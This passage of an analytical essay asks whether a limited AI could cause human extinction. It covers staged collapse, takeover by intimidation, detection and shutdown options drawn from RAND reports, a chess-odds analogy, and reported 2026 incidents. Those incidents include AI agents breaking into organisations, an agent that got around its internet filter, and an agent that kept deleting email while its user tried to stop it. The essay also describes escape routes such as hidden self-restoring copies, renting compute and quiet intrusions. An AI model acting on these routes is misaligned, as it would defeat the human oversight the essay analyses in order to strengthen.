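A disaster could cause extinction without killing everyone at once. RAND's team pointed out that an attacker could combine methods, so that one kills some of the people another missed. They also thought the risk of extinction could remain high even if enough people survived to continue the species, because a small population without a functioning society would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Chin also complains that researchers neglect such second-order effects, in which one harm leads to another.

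If the AI combined several methods, each could be less lethal, but the plan would demand more of the AI. It would have to gain control of two or three dangerous systems instead of one and use them in the right order, and it would have to use the later ones after much of the world's electricity had failed. An AI that makes many mistakes is usually less likely to succeed with a plan that has more parts.

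The AI would have less to do if it left the survivors to natural disasters. Suppose 8,000 people remain and their number doubles every 70 years. They would need about 700 years to reach 8 million. If their risk of extinction were 1 per cent per century, they would have about a 7 per cent chance of dying out during that time.

However, 1 per cent per century is probably too high for natural disasters. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, mostly as a small population with simple tools, and at that rate it would almost certainly have died out. This record is a little misleading, because only a species that survived could study it. The survivors of a modern collapse might also be worse off than their ancestors, with a damaged climate and few people who know how to live without shops. Even so, small groups of people have been quite good at surviving.

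So staged collapse can lead to extinction, and it is probably the most believable way for a limited AI to contribute to it, since the AI does not have to carry out the final stage. But the AI would still have to cause the initial disaster, which must kill nearly everyone. If hundreds of millions of people survived in many countries, later disasters would be much less likely to kill the rest.

### Could extinction happen by accident?

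Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would be immensely difficult to carry out even on purpose. An AI might still cause a disaster short of extinction without planning it, as people do.

His view fits ordinary accidents well, because nothing keeps them going once the cause has gone or people have reacted. In May 2010, trading programs drove down American share prices so fast that nearly a trillion dollars of value disappeared within minutes. A five-second automatic pause in one important market helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of the loss the same day. A disease that escaped from a laboratory would be much worse, since it would keep spreading by itself. But it would not search for people on a remote island, so it would probably cause a catastrophe rather than extinction.

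RAND's categories leave out a case between an accident and a plan for extinction, though. The medicine-designing AI in Armstrong's example didn't have extinction as its objective, but killing everyone was the best way to satisfy its goal. Such a system would have as much reason to kill the last survivor as one that had set out to cause extinction. RAND's requirement of an extinction objective should therefore include any goal that is better satisfied if everyone is dead. This makes the requirement easier to meet but doesn't change the other three, which were the difficult ones.

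The report also holds that nobody could release enough heat-trapping gas unintentionally, because the release would have to be hidden. But people have warmed the planet with carbon dioxide for two centuries, openly and unintentionally, because burning fuel was useful. An AI that ran factories solely to maximize output could in principle do the same with a more potent gas. However, it would need customers for hundreds of millions of tonnes of the gas, and governments already restrict many of these gases.

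### Does the AI need to kill everyone directly?

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that RAND asked the wrong question. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory, and instead show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million. An AI that had taken control in this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory therefore thinks the question that matters is whether an AI could take control, which is easier than killing everyone.

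One reader of the post objected that this moves the goalposts, and asked for an example of a strategy an AI could use. The organisation answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as has happened in many genocides, and that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry.

The argument shows that an AI could cause extinction without any weapon that kills everyone at once. It directly establishes that an AI could disempower humanity, but extinction follows only if the AI then wants people dead and no longer needs them.

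It also works much better for a superintelligence than for a simple AI. The Netherlands surrendered because German troops had been fighting in the country for four days, more cities faced bombing, and the government in Berlin could occupy and administer the country afterwards. A simple AI that had stolen passwords, or even disabled a power grid, would have nothing comparable. It might extort money by threatening more damage, as human criminals do. But to govern people for years, it would have to understand them well enough to spot disloyalty, settle disputes and choose officials, and a system that could do all that would not be simple.

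## Would people notice and stop it?

The fifth condition for extinction is that nobody stops the AI in time. A superintelligence might hide its plans until it was too late to resist, but a simple AI will probably give itself away long before then because it misjudges people, forgets its own rules and makes mistakes in public. Each failure also gives people warning of the next AI of the same kind.

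Suppose, using invented figures, that each simple AI let loose on the internet has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a way that makes the news and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. A newsworthy failure is then a thousand times as likely as extinction, so the chance that extinction comes first is only about 1 in 1,000. That chance stays the same however many AIs there are, because more attempts make both outcomes more likely. This partly answers the argument in *Minimum Viable Exterminator* that many attempts add up to a serious risk.

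But warnings help only if people act on them. With the same figures, if nobody does anything effective until the tenth scare, the chance that extinction comes first is about 1 per cent. If people wait until the hundredth, it is almost 10 per cent. Many failures also produce no warning. An AI that runs out of money or can't get into a server may leave no trace that anyone looks at, and an owner who does see the failure may just fix the fault and start the AI again.

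### A forecast from 2012

People who notice a rogue AI still have to remove it. Readers of Abram Demski's 2012 interview on LessWrong, part of Kruel's series, argued about how hard that would be.

Kruel was sceptical. He compared a new AI to a hundred scientists and strategists sent back in time to defeat the Roman Empire. He thought they would fail even with machine guns, because they would run out of ammunition while the Romans adapted. Someone replied that diplomats, healers and the founders of a new religion would be a better choice, because they could get the Romans to do the work for them.

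The most useful part of the argument was about computer security. One commenter pointed out that a correct program stays correct no matter how clever the attacker is, and that researchers had already built prototype operating systems with mathematical proofs of their security. The commenter was willing to bet that within ten years, most systems would not be open to remote attack unless a user did something careless. An AI that attacked machines across the internet would be easy to spot, because security researchers run decoy computers that record such attempts. A hundred random computers connected over the internet might do less than ten times the useful work of one.

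Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to the site, replied that reliable security was possible in principle but very unlikely in practice any time soon. An AI would need only a few hundred of the world's computers, provided they could run it. People could not remove it without severely disrupting the internet, because they wouldn't know which machines it was on. It could also leave behind simple programs that put it back together when the networks came back on. If breaking into computers became too hard, it could earn money and rent them.

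The ten years ended in 2022, though the commenter also gave a looser forecast of 10 to 15 years, which runs to 2027. The break-ins of 2026 don't show what share of computers is open to attack, so it's hard to say whether "most" was wrong. But the forecast was far too optimistic about the weaknesses that AI agents use. Agents got into real organisations by exploiting weak passwords and login details that people had left exposed. Proving a program correct doesn't prevent this, since a program that checks passwords perfectly will still let in anyone who has the password.

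The commenter also thought it would be surprising if an effective AI could fit on one machine. Nesov expected that a single computer might eventually be enough, and he was right, since the largest open-weight models now fit on one server. The commenter was partly right about visibility. PyPI quickly caught Mythos 5's malicious package, but at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing.

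Nobody has yet reported an AI that survived a shutdown by restoring itself from hidden copies, as Nesov described, and the models in AISI's 2025 tests struggled to set up lasting copies. But some of OpenAI's agents got back into its software store with keys that an earlier group had left behind, so an attack can outlive the AI that started it even if that AI never copies itself.

The commenter's best suggestion was to choose defences that would be worth having even if AI never became dangerous, such as better auditing of financial transactions. Better auditing would also make it harder for an AI to follow Nesov's alternative plan of earning money and renting computers.

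### How much skill makes up for fewer resources?

People start with nearly all the world's money, weapons and power stations. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used an experiment to try to explore whether that is enough to beat a cleverer opponent. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity facing an advanced AI to an amateur who can't expect to beat a grandmaster. But strong chess players often give weaker ones a head start by removing some of their own pieces.

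titotal has a rating of about 1,100, and the program Stockfish 14 has one of about 3,549. By the usual formula, that gives titotal a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million in an even game.

| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | Result for titotal |
|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | about half of the games won |
| Rook | first draw after about 20 losses, first win about 30 games later |
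| Knight | lost every game |

titotal won by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the traditional count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, titotal began with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30 per cent. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, an advantage of 50 per cent. Each equal exchange made the extra queen more important and left the program with fewer pieces for setting traps.

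titotal concluded that there is always some level of disadvantage that intelligence can't overcome, but did not claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict. In the real world there are secrets, betrayals and new inventions, all of which favour the cleverer side. On the other hand, the difference in resources could be far larger than a queen, especially if people discover the AI early.

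Later chess programs have made the result look less reassuring. Stockfish chooses moves assuming that its opponent will reply well, which is a poor way to recover from a lost position. Developers of another program, Leela, trained versions of it to play with missing pieces and exploit human mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against strong club players and masters. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans had at least 90 minutes each, while Leela moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. According to Stockfish's analysis, every human who won played with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

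*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results from online games and notes that they probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who keep winning stop playing or choose a smaller head start. A reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela after about 40 minutes and nine or ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

The chess analogy changes a great deal when the AI is the weaker player. A simple AI has less general intelligence and far fewer resources than its opponents, so it is in titotal's position without the extra queen. With a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game, titotal would need to play about 900,000 of them to have a 50 per cent chance of winning at least one. Somebody could run that many AIs, but people who stopped one could improve their defences before the next attempt.

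But Leela is in one sense a very simple AI, since it can only play chess, and it beats masters from a losing position because it is so good at getting people to make mistakes. An AI with a similar talent for fraud or breaking into computers could win many contests of that kind even if it were hopeless at everything else. Its opponents would have to beat it some other way, such as by cutting off its electricity. Something similar happened to Leela in Jerusalem, when a computer crash made it lose a game it would probably have won.

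A head start is also worth less to people who don't know how to use it. The chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of roughly international-master strength, but perhaps only 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Armies and power stations won't help people much if they don't realise they are in a contest or can't agree on what to do.

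### An incompetent AI and an incompetent response

Ihor Kendiukhov thinks people might respond very badly. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that most stories about AI takeover are written to convince sceptics, so they assume that people will defend themselves fairly well, which means the AI has to be brilliant to win. He wants more attention paid to the possibility that a much less capable AI succeeds because people keep making elementary mistakes.

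He gives several real examples. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the reward signal in a model's training. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, the director of alignment connected an agent to her email account. It began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer. Another Meta agent posted an answer without permission, and an employee who followed its bad advice accidentally gave colleagues access to sensitive data.

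In Kendiukhov's scenarios, people ignore warnings in much the same way. A government tells a company to turn off its safety filters because they are hurting industry. Companies reject a safety method because it raises costs by 2 per cent. Some people openly help a hostile AI because they find it exciting or profitable. Their work on a dangerous virus is slow and partly documented in public. Those who object have no power to stop it. titotal, whose chess experiment makes a case for optimism, also wrote *Slopworld 2035*, a similar story in which hype and greed allow AI that is dumber than people to destroy humanity.

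Kendiukhov's examples are good evidence that clever people at rich companies can be careless with AI, but weaker evidence about how people would respond to a serious threat. Nobody died in any of them, and somebody intervened once the damage was obvious. People might be much more alert after an AI had killed a thousand people than after one had deleted some emails.

His AIs are also not simple. He describes them as slightly above human level in the areas that matter and able to do original scientific work, though not to improve themselves rapidly. For a less able AI to succeed, the human response would have to be even less competent, and at some point the people involved would have to be helping it on purpose.

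One reader of his post objected that incompetence would probably cause smaller disasters first. AI development depends on chip factories, research laboratories and a working internet, and a disaster could ruin these and still leave many survivors. In the reader's example, AIs become good at hacking and fraud but remain bad at writing secure code. The internet fills with scams and faulty software until people go back to paper, and nobody can build a more dangerous AI. This is plausible for a single worldwide collapse, but less so if the damage is uneven and some companies keep their own networks working.

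Another reader hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. Kendiukhov agreed that most futures in which people survive probably include something like this. How much an institution learns from a near miss depends partly on how easy the lesson is to apply. For example, a company that would readily change a password may resist giving up its most profitable product.

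### Could people switch it off?

Turning the computer off, a common answer to warnings about AI, works only if people can find the computer. In the worst case, copies of the AI would be running on machines in many countries, and people would have to consider turning off much of the world's equipment at once.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considers three measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

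The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The computers might still survive, because a metal-clad building without windows reduces the pulse tenfold and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulses would probably do more damage to the electricity grid, which people also need. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer thinks this option may not be workable.

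The second is to shut down the internet. In principle, governments could do this in three ways.

1. They could get the largest network companies to stop directing traffic to each other. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act together.
2. They could turn off the central directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. Only 12 organisations run it, nine of them American, and most lookups would probably fail after a day. But a program can store the numerical addresses and go on using them.
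3. They could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these, along with more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

At best, these measures would stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and delete those copies, and they would have to do it without the internet. The shutdown would also do enormous damage, because hospitals, banks, power companies and armies all depend on the network. A reader living in China, commenting on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post about how a superhuman AI might defeat humanity, said that losing the connection for even a few weeks would do serious harm there. A government would hesitate to cause that much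 damage to stop an AI that had so far only stolen some money.

The third option is to fight the AI with other software. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would search for the AI and delete it. Both ideas are speculative, and both types of software could get out of control, much as the Morris worm escaped its author's control.

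Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. But he had in mind a very capable opponent that could survive without human maintenance. A simple AI can't do that. It also may not be able to rebuild its connections after a shutdown, though this is uncertain because navigating computer networks is one of the things current AI agents do best.

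Vermeer also deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. He says these would probably be better whenever people know where the AI is running. They are the obvious first response to a simple AI, since a cloud company can close an account, a bank can freeze a payment, and a server's owner can unplug it. These measures work badly only if the AI has spread widely before anyone looks for it, so detecting it early matters more than having a powerful last resort.

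People also need to know who or what is behind an attack. In an exercise that RAND ran four times, participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible if the culprit was an AI that had already spread as widely as in the exercise.

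A simple AI could benefit from that confusion without planning to. Its attacks would look much like those of human criminals, and officials would probably suspect the usual human culprits first. A wrong guess could do more harm than a delay if it led to retaliation against another country.

### How quickly people reacted in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long it takes people to notice a misbehaving AI.

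| Incident | Time until someone noticed or acted |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5's malicious package | about an hour, by PyPI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI |
| Break-in at the Medicare statistics site | 54 days, by OpenAI |
| Earliest break-ins by Anthropic's models | about three months, by Anthropic |

People who were looking for attacks found them quickly. The companies running the agents were much slower, although they had the records of what their agents were doing. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. An earlier sign came at the beginning of July, when the agents crashed OpenAI's software store, but OpenAI just replaced it.

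Quieter intrusions went unnoticed for longer. After finding the Medicare breach, OpenAI took 30 days to tell the Australian government. An AI gathering money and computers for a larger project would do best to make small, quiet intrusions like this one. The table doesn't count intrusions that nobody has found.

Once the companies knew, they fixed the particular fault and also paused some training and testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The company announced the pause on 18 August, about four weeks after it discovered the attack, and kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

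The first pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

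It is encouraging that a company would delay its main product for this reason. But OpenAI itself decided each time whether to stop or restart, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after lifting its pause on the large training run. Someone running an open-weight model at home might not stop at all.

Governments moved more slowly and asked for less. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China. On 29 September, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord, which is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

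Eighty days would be fast enough to interrupt a scheme that had to release industrial gases for decades, but far too slow for a disease that crosses the world in a few weeks. Still, people can protect themselves from what an AI has done before they identify the AI or agree on how to regulate it. For example, American Samoa closed its ports in 1918 without knowing what caused the influenza.
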